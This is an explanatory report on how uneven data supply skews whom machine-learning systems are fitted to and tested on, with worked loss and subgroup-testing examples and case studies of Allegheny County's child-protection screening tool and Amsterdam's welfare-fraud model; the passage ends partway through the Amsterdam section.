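# How uneven data availability shapes which populations AI systems are tested and optimized on

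## How data supply decides whom a system is fitted to and tested on

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a system that transcribes speech or flags doubtful insurance claims, developers collect recordings or past claims with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to those answers. Nearly everything now called artificial intelligence is made with some version of this procedure. How well a system works for a given person therefore depends in part on whether the collection included people like them, and collections grow where records already exist or cost little to make.

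Developers fit a model on a training set and measure its performance on a test set of examples held back from the fitting. A benchmark is a published test set with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare their systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarking as a competition among model builders in which anything goes on the training set and researchers rank the models on the test set. Benchmarks have helped to set the goals and research agendas of the whole field, as *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, points out.

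The *dataset population* is the people whose records, words or judgments a dataset contains. The *deployment population* is everyone the finished system is used on, plus anyone else its output affects. The two populations may differ, and *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) bases its account of how harm arises on this point. A group's *data share* is the fraction of the dataset that comes from it, which may be far from its share of the deployment population. Of the 1.2 million labeled photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset for image recognition, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were worse at recognizing, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. A *coverage gap* exists when a group in the deployment population is missing or nearly missing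 from the dataset population.

Datasets can also misrepresent the people they include. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the one they care about, such as arrests in place of crimes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the problem with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects pictures of women until both sexes are equally represented, and the errors fall. Her colleague's model predicts which job candidates are suitable, based on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it rates women lower. He collects more data on women too, but the model's behavior doesn't change because his labels are the raters' opinions, and the new records contain the same opinions as the old ones.

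### Where the data come from

Few large datasets were collected for their present use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) observe in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* that many started as records kept for control purposes or as material scraped from the internet. Developers generally get data about people from public administration, from the by-products of commerce and online life, or by paying for it.

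*Administrative data* are the records that public bodies create when they deliver services or enforce rules, such as benefit claims, school rolls and police stops. They are most detailed on people who deal with the state often. They can also lack outcomes for some cases, because an agency may know how a case turned out only if an official chose to look into it (the problem of selective labels). Suresh and Guttag note a similar gap in medicine, where data on a condition may exist only for patients who seemed ill enough to bring in for further screening.

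Commerce and online activity produce far more data. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, the Data Provenance Initiative (2024) audited widely used datasets and found that web crawls, social media platforms and synthetic (software-generated) data have overtaken every other source since 2019. Public training data now covers more languages and places, but their relative representation has not improved significantly since 2013. Some people hardly appear in the data at all. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, now use the internet, which leaves about 2 billion who write nothing that a web crawl could collect. Others may still write about them, and a lender or a welfare office may still use a model to assess them.

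Developers can also pay people, in principle from any population, to read sentences aloud, label pictures or compare a chatbot's answers. But Paullada and colleagues recount that the field came to regard skilled annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire" and moved to web scraping and online piecework, on platforms where workers are interchangeable. They quote a data scientist on the prevailing attitude: "if it is available to us, we ingest it."

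Tests draw on the same supply of data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, according to this review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever examples are easiest to get.

A large dataset can still leave out the most serious cases. In an interview for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a product owner in fleet analytics said that a team can study 10,000 vehicle crashes and believe it understands crashes, even though the most violent impacts destroy the recording hardware inside the vehicle. The product owner estimated that the missing tenth of crashes accounts for 95% of fatal accidents.

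### Groups count by their records

During training, the algorithm tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, and the standard method averages it over every record in the training set. If the records fall into groups, that average splits into a weighted sum:

L(θ) = Σ α_g × L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, α_g for the data share of group g, and L_g(θ) for the average loss on that group's records. The sum weights each group by its number of records, regardless of how many people it has or how much they stand to lose from a mistake. A customer with fifty transactions therefore weighs as much as fifty customers with one each. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) notes that minority groups such as non-native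 speakers "contribute less to the training objective" and so tend to suffer higher loss. The right weights are different for the people a system will meet in use. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) writes the loss across a whole population as the same kind of sum, but weights each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the data.

A toy case gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose the model is a single number, θ, which serves as the answer for everybody. Group A supplies 90% of the data, and the best value for its members is 0. Group B supplies 10%, and its best value is 1. The loss is the squared distance from the best value, so training minimizes

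0.9 × θ² + 0.1 × (1 − θ)²

The slope of this curve is zero where 1.8θ = 0.2(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.1. At that value, group A's loss is 0.01 and group B's is 0.81, which is 81 times as large.

On a test set from the same source, again nine parts A to one part B, the model's average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the deployment population is half A and half B, the average loss there is 0.41, more than four times the published figure. Comparing rival models on the same test set would not correct this. A model with θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 for each group, so it is better for the half-and-half population. But its test-set loss is also 0.25, nearly three times that of the first model, so a developer who chooses by test score will reject it.

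Holding back a test set catches one kind of failure, in which a model has fitted the quirks of its training examples and does poorly on new ones from the same source. People often say a model that passes this test "generalizes." In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) warn that the word overstates what the test shows, because the held-out examples represent only the original dataset.

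The imbalance can also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated an online service that retrained on its current users, who left in proportion to the errors they encountered. The two groups of users were equal in size, and the model started with similar, high accuracy on both. Even so, small random differences in accuracy led a few members of one group to leave, and the next round of training then slightly favored the other group. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from the group that had fallen behind. The rule for leaving was an assumption, and people who have no alternative to a service may stay however badly it works.

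### When a small share does little harm

The one-number model is an extreme case because it cannot treat A and B differently. With one more input, either group membership or something correlated with it, the model can answer 0 for A and 1 for B, which brings the loss to zero for both groups whatever their shares. Present-day models are flexible enough to make such distinctions routinely, so a small share of the data need not mean that a model performs poorly for that group. The remaining question is whether the group has enough records for the algorithm to learn what is particular to it.

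Rolf and colleagues model this with a formula for the error on group g, given n_g records from the group and n records in all:

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

One part of the error on a group, scaled by σ, falls only as the group's own records accumulate. Another part falls as records about anyone accumulate, and the remainder (δ) does not change with more data. If σ is close to zero, data about other people reduces the error just as well as the group's own data, but if σ is large, no other data can substitute for it.

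Training on data from a group improves a model's accuracy for that group in some cases but not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation of the images predicted this difference, while a group's scarcity in the earlier training data and poor initial performance did not. These results are good evidence against the assumption that balancing a dataset always helps.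 They are weaker evidence about people who are absent from the data altogether, because the starting models had trained on a random part of the same data, in which every group could appear.

When a group has some data but too little, developers can reweight by multiplying the loss on each record by its group's population share divided by that group's data share. For the half-and-half population above, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The fit moves to 0.5 and both groups have a loss of 0.25. Each record from B now counts nine times as much as one from A, so a few unusual records from B can shift the whole model. Rolf and colleagues found in experiments on five datasets that reweighting and a related method helped most when one group's share was very small, but helped less than a better-composed training set would have. Reweighting made little difference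 for two of the datasets, and it increased the errors for a set of book reviews.

In their analysis, if σ and p are the same for every group, the data mix that minimizes average error across the population gives each group a share proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). Small groups are then overrepresented relative to their population. With two groups and p = 1, for example, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the records. The first few hundred records from a small group improve the model more than the next few hundred from a large one, so even a developer who cares only about average error has reason to seek out data from minorities. In real datasets, the exponents differed between groups and the estimates shifted from sample to sample, so the precise percentages are not very reliable.

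Reweighting cannot help a group with no data, because the reweighting ratio is undefined when the group's data share is zero and there are no records to apply it to. A flexible model will still produce an answer for the missing group by extrapolating from other groups, unless the system returns nothing, which is algorithmic exclusion. That answer may be good if the group resembles the others in the ways that matter, or it may be badly wrong. Someone has to test the system on the group to find out, but a developer with no training records from a group usually has no test records from it either.

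### How a small group disappears from a test

Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 people, ten of whom belong to a group for which it is wrong 30% of the time. For the other 990, it is wrong 10% of the time. The expected number of errors is 3 + 99 = 102, so the overall error rate is 10.2%, compared with 10% if the system worked equally well for the group. Chance moves the overall rate in a test of this size by about one percentage point either way, so nobody could detect the group's higher error rate from the overall figure.

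A *subgroup result*, the error rate for one group on its own, is close to useless when the test includes only ten people from that group. If the true error rate is 30% for the group and 10% for everyone else, the expected number of errors in the group is three, but the probability of seeing one or none is 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 15%. In roughly one test in seven, then, the system would appear to serve the group at least as well as everyone else, despite making errors three times as often. A group with a true error rate of 10% would also show three or more errors in about 7% of tests, so three errors are only weak evidence that the system serves a group worse.

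Audits that compare groups often need more people from each group than the test data contain. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing method for models that predict medical risk, considers a gap of five percentage points between two groups in how often the model catches true cases. An 80% chance of detecting that gap should take roughly 8,000 people in each group, but in simulations groups of that size gave only a 73% chance. All 78 patient groups in the accompanying benchmark were too small. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) had adequate numbers for only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups. Better statistical methods can measure the uncertainty more accurately but cannot remove it. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis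 Testing for Fairness* (2025), the evidence for a subgroup with only a few members may stay inconclusive however large the disparity looks.

Published scores rarely include a measure of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A table of such scores can also omit a group as small as ten, and readers will not know that the group is missing.

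### What "representative" means

The usual demand is that data be representative. Article 10(3) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative." The word has several conflicting meanings, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard sort into three measurable ones.

A sample can be a *reflection* of a population, with every group having the same share in both. The distance between the two distributions measures how closely they match. One common choice is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of soil. A sample can instead provide *coverage*, including the population's variety without keeping its proportions. A standard measure of coverage is the entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is group i's share of the sample. It is highest when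 all shares are equal. A sample can also consist of *representatives*, typical cases that each stand for a group, such as the member closest to the group's average.

A population of 90% A and 10% B shows the conflict. A sample with the same 90/10 split matches the population perfectly but has an entropy of 0.33. A 50/50 sample has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two groups, but matches the population poorly. The 90/10 sample is better for estimating the overall error rate. The 50/50 sample is better for estimating how B fares, and it can still give the overall rate if each group's result is weighted by its share of the population. The test of 1,000 people may have matched its population very well, which is why it failed the group of ten.

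Researchers who call a dataset representative do not always say whether they mean that it covers a population or that it is a miniature of it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference. Sixty-six appealed to coverage in some form, 15 to the miniature, and some to both, while ten simply asserted that their data were representative. Chasalow and Levy conclude that a claim of representativeness usually has to name the population and the characteristics in question. To check such a claim, an auditor would need full access to the data or a large random sample, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that existing policy often does not oblige companies to provide either.

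### Service and judgment

Having a larger share of the data generally benefits a group when the system serves its members, as speech recognition and translation do, because more records from the group mean fewer errors for them. It can harm them when the system selects people for investigation, refusal or penalty, because their records supply the grounds for suspicion. In those systems, a person with few records may be better off than a person with many.

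Which errors an auditor should count depends on whether a model is used to help people or to punish them. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, calls these uses assistive and punitive interventions. When a model selects people for extra support, the harm falls on those it misses, since those it selects by mistake lose nothing. When it selects people for punishment, the harm falls on those it selects by mistake. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to language models. The rule is useful, but it assumes that everyone agrees on whether an intervention is assistive or punitive, and a family may see an official who offers help as an inspector.

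The standard remedy for a coverage gap is to collect more data. Rolf and colleagues favor purposeful collection but acknowledge that targeting particular groups can put an undue burden of surveillance on them. Chasalow and Levy go further and ask who benefits or is harmed when data become representative. They cite a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us."

In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies pointed to the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among African Americans, as one would expect so soon after slavery. Larger samples would only have strengthened the insurers' case. From 1884 onward, campaigners won anti-discrimination laws in a number of Northern states. They argued that death rates from the years of slavery could not represent African Americans'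 future in freedom, and that Black customers had a right to equal terms regardless of the data.

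## Families known to public services: child-protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, call screeners decide which reports of neglect lead to a caseworker's visit. A visit may lead to support for the family or to a judge ordering a child's removal. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first statistical model of its kind in child welfare, to help them decide. The model uses administrative data, so it has the most information about families that have dealt with public agencies before.

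### From a report to a score

Pennsylvania requires its counties to investigate every allegation of abuse, but lets them decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The score is used only for these discretionary cases. Before 2016, screeners could look up everyone named in a report in the county's data warehouse, which links the records of many public agencies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that this gave them hundreds of data elements per case, which they struggled to use systematically. Screeners also rarely learned how a case had turned out. In a 2024 summary of research on the tool, Allegheny County reports that screeners were investigating almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissing one in four of the highest-risk ones.

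The tool condenses the warehouse records into one number:

1. The screener checks the names in the report against the warehouse and adds anyone else who lives in the household.
2. For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years.
3. The software converts the probability to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of past *child-referrals* (one child on one report), so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for predicted risk.
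4. The screener sees a single result for the household, based on its highest-scoring child.
5. If that score is high or low enough, and the children are of certain ages, a recommendation replaces the number on the screen.

The county calls these recommendations the high-risk and low-risk protocols and has changed their limits over time. The 2019 rules below come from *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the model's second version. The 2024 rules come from the county's research summary.

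| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol (default: investigate) | Highest score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under; 24% of reports | Highest score 18–20 and a child under 16 |
| Low-risk protocol (default: do not investigate) | Highest score below 11 and every child 12 or over; 4% of reports | Highest score 1–12 and every child 7 or over |
| Number shown, no recommendation | All other reports; 72% | All other reports |

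A supervisor can override the high-risk default but has to justify the decision in writing. In an early study that the county cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults. The investigator who then visits the family never sees the score.

Showing only the highest score enlarges the high-risk group. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child-referrals, but 24% of reports fell under the high-risk protocol in 2019. If two siblings' scores were independent, the chance of at least one being in the top 15% would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Siblings share most of their records, so the effect is smaller than this, but it grows with the number of children in the home.

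### The records behind the model

The developers, a team led from Auckland University of Technology, built version 2 from 82,211 child-referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014. They used only the 45,801 that the county had investigated, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the others (the problem of selective labels). They fitted the model on 70% of these records and tested it on the rest. They used LASSO regression, which gives each predictor a weight and sets the weights of less useful ones to zero. It kept 126 of 451 candidate predictors.

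Version 2 drew on child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioral-health and birth records. Version 1 had also used records of cash assistance (TANF) and food assistance (SNAP). The developers dropped these for a technical reason, because the fields had changed over time and no longer matched the data used for the first model. They dropped most of the behavioral-health fields for a similar reason, but kept whether each person had ever used a behavioral-health service and how recently. Several of the remaining sources cover poorer people more fully than richer ones.

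The county wants to know which children will come to serious harm, but it has no reliable record of that. The model instead predicts removal from home, a proxy that is itself a decision by the child-protection system. Version 1 also predicted a second proxy, whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped it partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls, and partly because Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage.

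The developers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing would give 50%. Version 2 reached 76.0% overall, 74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for non-Black children. The published accuracy of version 1, about 77% to 78%, was too high because siblings could be split between the training and test data. For version 2, the developers kept all the children on a report in the same set.

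Underrepresentation in the data cannot explain the lower figure for Black children, who account for 36,302 of the 82,211 child-referrals (44%) in a county where 13% of residents are Black. Their large share of the data did not improve accuracy for them, as it might in speech recognition.

### Contact with government as a sign of risk

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit of statisticians, audited the tool's design. *The Devil is in the Details* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023) contains the full audit. The same team also summarized it for general readers (Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues).

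According to the team, the developers found their predictors by searching the county's databases for characteristics that went with past removals. The team argues that these databases do not represent the county as a whole, because people who have more contact with government are over-represented in them. For example, Black girls in the county were ten times as likely as white girls to end up in the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times as likely as white boys. The county also has much less information on residents with higher incomes, because it does not record health care that people obtain privately. The developers could choose predictors only from the data the county holds, and those predictors are more common in some groups than in others. The team concludes that the tool is likely to rate the over-represented groups as riskier because the government has more data about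 them, whatever the danger to their children.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that a model built on public-service records treats the use of those services as a warning sign, and that families who can pay for therapy or drug treatment leave no such record.

Suppose that 100 of 1,100 reported families have a parent with a drinking problem, which raises the chance of serious harm to a child from 2% to 10%. Half of these parents go to a public clinic, and the other half pay for private treatment. The risk is 10% among the 50 families with a clinic record and (1,000 × 2% + 50 × 10%) / 1,050, or about 2.4%, among the 1,050 without one. A model fitted to these records will therefore rate a family that used the public clinic as about four times riskier than a family with the same problem that used private treatment. Each estimate is correct on average for the families that receive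 it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect this disparity, and more clinic records would not correct it.

In this example, the model underestimates the danger in the wealthier family but does not overestimate it in the poorer one. Missing records alone can cause the underestimate. The model would overestimate the danger in the poorer family only if the label were also skewed, for example because caseworkers removed children more readily from families whose histories they could read. Researchers can use an outcome recorded outside the child-protection system to check whether the label exaggerates the danger in families with long records. To measure how much danger the model misses, they need information about families without records.

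The audit also criticized how the tool reports its scores. Using data from 2010 to 2014, Gerchick and colleagues estimated that the highest-score rule would label about 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. They ran the model on records that predate the tool, so these figures do not reflect decisions that screeners made with it. According to the team, other designs would have narrowed the gap with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The NCJA, an American criminal justice association, reports similar figures from a Carnegie Mellon University study, in which the tool recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and under 21% of those involving white children. Social workers narrowed that gap when they made the actual decisions.

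Some of the tool's predictors never expire. A stay in the county jail counts no matter when or why it happened, and a larger household is more likely to include someone who has been jailed there. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023) objected that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse. Many families do not know that the tool exists.

The county can fairly answer that the skew in its records is older than the model. Screeners could already look up the same jail and clinic records, and they had little guidance on how to weigh them. The ethicists the county commissioned also compared the tool with the alternatives. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page on the county's website, they approved it because they judged it more accurate and saw an ethical problem in not using the most accurate measure. However,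 a screener who hears about a private therapist on the phone can take that into account, while the model can't because it has no field for it.

### Checking removal against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues recognized that a model trained on removals of children from their homes may predict how an institution responds rather than the danger to the child. To check, they linked the model's scores to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most of the county's children use the hospital, so its records include children whose families pay for private care.

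Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of other referred children of going to the hospital afterwards with an injury. The odds ratio was 1.46 for injuries that suggested abuse and 1.71 for suicide attempts and self-harm, which the developers group under "suicide." This is good evidence that the score reflects more than caseworkers' habits, and it weakens the claim that families with long records look dangerous only because the county has watched them.

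The check is less reassuring for Black children. Their odds ratio for injury was 1.41, against 1.89 for non-Black children, so a high-risk label was less predictive of injury for them. As a placebo test, the developers also looked at cancer, which the score should not predict because neglect does not cause it. For all children together, the association was weak and could have been due to chance. Among non-Black children, however, the odds of a hospital visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). Some of the association with injuries may therefore come from differences in health or in the use of this hospital.

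Every child in the comparison had been reported. The results show that, among these children, those with high scores fare worse than those with lower scores. They do not include the injury rate among unreported children or show whether a low score means the same thing for wealthy and poor families.

The county also cites a comparison from California between a similar model and the checklist that caseworkers already used. Of the 7% of children whom the model rated riskiest, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist rated riskiest. The model clearly predicted foster care better, but the child-protection system itself decides who enters foster care, so this result adds little to the hospital data in answering the objection about labels.

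### Racial gaps before and after the tool

The county's main reply on race is *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023), by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom disclose that they helped build the tool. The researchers used more than 90,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare how the county treated reports about Black and white children before and after August 2016. For the earlier years, they calculated the scores that version 3 of the model would have given.

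Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated reports about Black children more often at every level of risk. Afterward, the gap among reports with scores of 19 or 20 fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Across all reports, it started at 10.9 points and fell by about 2. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, a 2022 draft by the same researchers, found no significant change across all reports but a similar drop among those with the highest scores. The result for the highest scores is therefore firmer. It also fits the way the tool works, because the high-risk protocol sends those reports for investigation by default.

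The gap seems to have closed mainly because the county investigated more high-scoring white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not claim that this left anyone better off, because they had no estimate of an investigation's benefits or harms. They also found that the racial gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2, and offered two possible reasons. The tool may bring help to Black families early enough to avoid a removal, or it may flag Black families at low risk of removal whom screeners would otherwise have left alone, which would lower the average removal rate among the Black families investigated.

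The design also has limits. Because the county investigates all abuse reports, there is no unaffected group to compare with the change in investigations, and other reforms in the same years may have contributed to that change. Comparing families with equal scores is also valid only if the score is a fair measure of risk for both races. Rittenhouse and colleagues state this condition, but the hospital results for version 2 give some reason to doubt that it holds.

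Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool under contract to the county. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a September 2023 summary of their second study, reports that investigations rose by 2 percentage points overall, with fewer low-risk and more high-risk families investigated. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, although the summary does not mark this as statistically significant. The evaluations differ on whether investigators then found more families who needed services. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the share of investigations leading to an open case rose by almost 9 points, while the Stanford team found that it fell by 8. The fall was about as large for abuse reports, which the tool does not influence, and the county now calls the evidence on this point inconclusive.

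### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence that such a tool can protect children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomized trial in a Colorado county that Allegheny County identifies as Larimer. The developers of the Allegheny tool had built a similar model there, which also predicts removal but relies mostly on a household's past involvement with child protection. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The team of social workers discussing a report could see the score for about half of the households, chosen at random.

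Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state. Injury admissions were 21% lower when the score was available, a drop of about 0.03 per child from a base of 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with the worst outcomes fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not specified this comparison in advance.

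The workers did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and no more of the families with high scores. But they became better at identifying children in danger, and their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that a ready summary of a family's history freed the workers to think about the new allegation, which the model does not use.

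The Larimer trial supports Allegheny's tool less than the county's use of the trial implies, because Larimer's workers could ignore the score and it triggered no default action. Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that forced investigations of high-scoring children, and it probably did worse than workers who saw the score and decided for themselves. Allegheny's high-risk protocol is a softer version of that rule. The protocol also seems to be the feature that narrowed the racial gap, so the trial's benefits to children and Allegheny's gains in racial equality may come from different parts of the design.

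The trial provides little evidence about race, because only about 170 of the children were Black and some comparisons rest on groups of as few as 23. When workers had no score, Black children with low scores were far more likely than others to be investigated, and this difference largely disappeared when workers had the score. The gap in harm between Black children and others also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction across disadvantaged groups, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how a software command handled the data. The county's 2023 summary still marks the trial's reduction in hospitalization gaps as significant.

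Other research is mixed on how much attention staff pay to scores. In Allegheny's first year with the tool, a fault produced some wrong scores. The county reports that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones on their screens, so they were evidently using other information. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context, which is close to the ACLU's complaint.

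### Do narrower racial gaps answer the objection about poverty?

Comparing scores by race mostly does not reveal differences by income. Race and income are correlated in Allegheny County, but a tool can treat Black and white families alike and still treat poor and wealthy families differently. In the example of the two clinics, suppose that Black and white parents use the public clinic at equal rates. The racial gap is then zero, but the family with the public record still scores four times as high as the family with the private therapist.

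A white family usually reaches a score of 19 or 20 because its members have been in contact with child protection, the jail or other public systems. Investigating more of these families closes the gap in scrutiny between Black and white families with long public records, but wealthier families who deal with their troubles privately are no more visible to the county than before. Eubanks's argument is therefore consistent with every number in the county's reply.

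The Colorado trial addresses the question more directly, because Grimon and Mills compared children in families that received food assistance with other children. Without the tool, the low-income children suffered more harm, and workers did not investigate their families at a higher rate. The tool seemed to help low-income children more, but the narrowing of the gap was not statistically significant. In the simulations, a rule based on the score alone would have placed disproportionate scrutiny on low-income and Hispanic children, which the workers' judgment prevented. This is the most direct support for the objection in any of these evaluations, and it comes from researchers who favor the tool, but it applies only to the score used alone. The trial gives some reason for optimism about social workers using the score alongside their own judgment.

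The county may be able to run a better test. Hospital records normally show how a family pays, so researchers could compare injuries among children who have the same score but different kinds of insurance. If low-scoring children with private insurance were hurt more often than low-scoring children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the model would be underestimating the danger in families with fewer public records. If the rates matched, the gap in the records would matter less than critics suppose. The test would still leave out families whom nobody reports. In Allegheny, agencies make 23% of neglect reports, schools 13% and the police or courts 12%, so contact with institutions affects who enters the system before the model scores anyone.

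The published evaluations count investigations, open cases, removals and hospital visits. None quantifies the harm a needless investigation does to a family, and that harm falls mainly on the people with the most records. The county describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others with experience of the system raised such harms, saying that these tools widen surveillance and that the money would do more good if it went to families. The county considers many of these concerns unjustified. It has evidence on racial disparities, but the concern about surveillance is harder to dismiss by comparing Black and white families.

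### The tool in 2026

Version 2 of the tool replaced the original in late 2018, and version 3 followed in 2019 after another change in the available data. Version 3 was the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in June 2023, and no later version appears in the county's published material. The tool was still in use in October 2026, according to the county's website, but the version is not named there. The documents listed on the county's analytics page (Allegheny County, 2019) cover only the first two versions, so the predictors and the accuracy figures by race describe a model the county has since replaced. Grimon and Mills cite an internal county report from 2019 with an AUC of 72%, lower than the 76% published for version 2.

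The county has also changed how it describes the score. An earlier version of its web page said, as the technical reports do, that the tool predicts removal from home. The current page, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years." Unless the county has changed the model's target without announcing it, the page now describes a proxy for harm, removal from home, as if it were harm itself, and a parent reading it would not learn that the two differ.

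In January 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Several people had filed civil rights complaints in fall 2022, and two sources said that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file. The concern included parents with mental health problems, whose use of public services appears in the behavioral-health records. The department does not seem to have announced any finding, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still open.

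## Welfare applicants: Amsterdam's fraud-screening pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to send it to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home, and the investigation may delay payments. Between 2019 and 2023, the city built and tested a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision. Like the Allegheny tool, the model learned from *selective labels*, here the outcomes of applications that a caseworker had found suspicious enough to investigate.

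Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which makes the consequences of selective labels easier to trace. The city gave its code and the results of many tests to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that published a detailed analysis. City officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials using algorithmic risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

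### A model built on past suspicions

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one official then checked whether the case merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

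The city fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation-worthy," whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. A model fitted to this data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve an investigation, and that faulty applications look the same in both sets, as do sound ones. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. In the real population, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.096, so the city would be investigating some people who had about a 9% chance of a serious fault.

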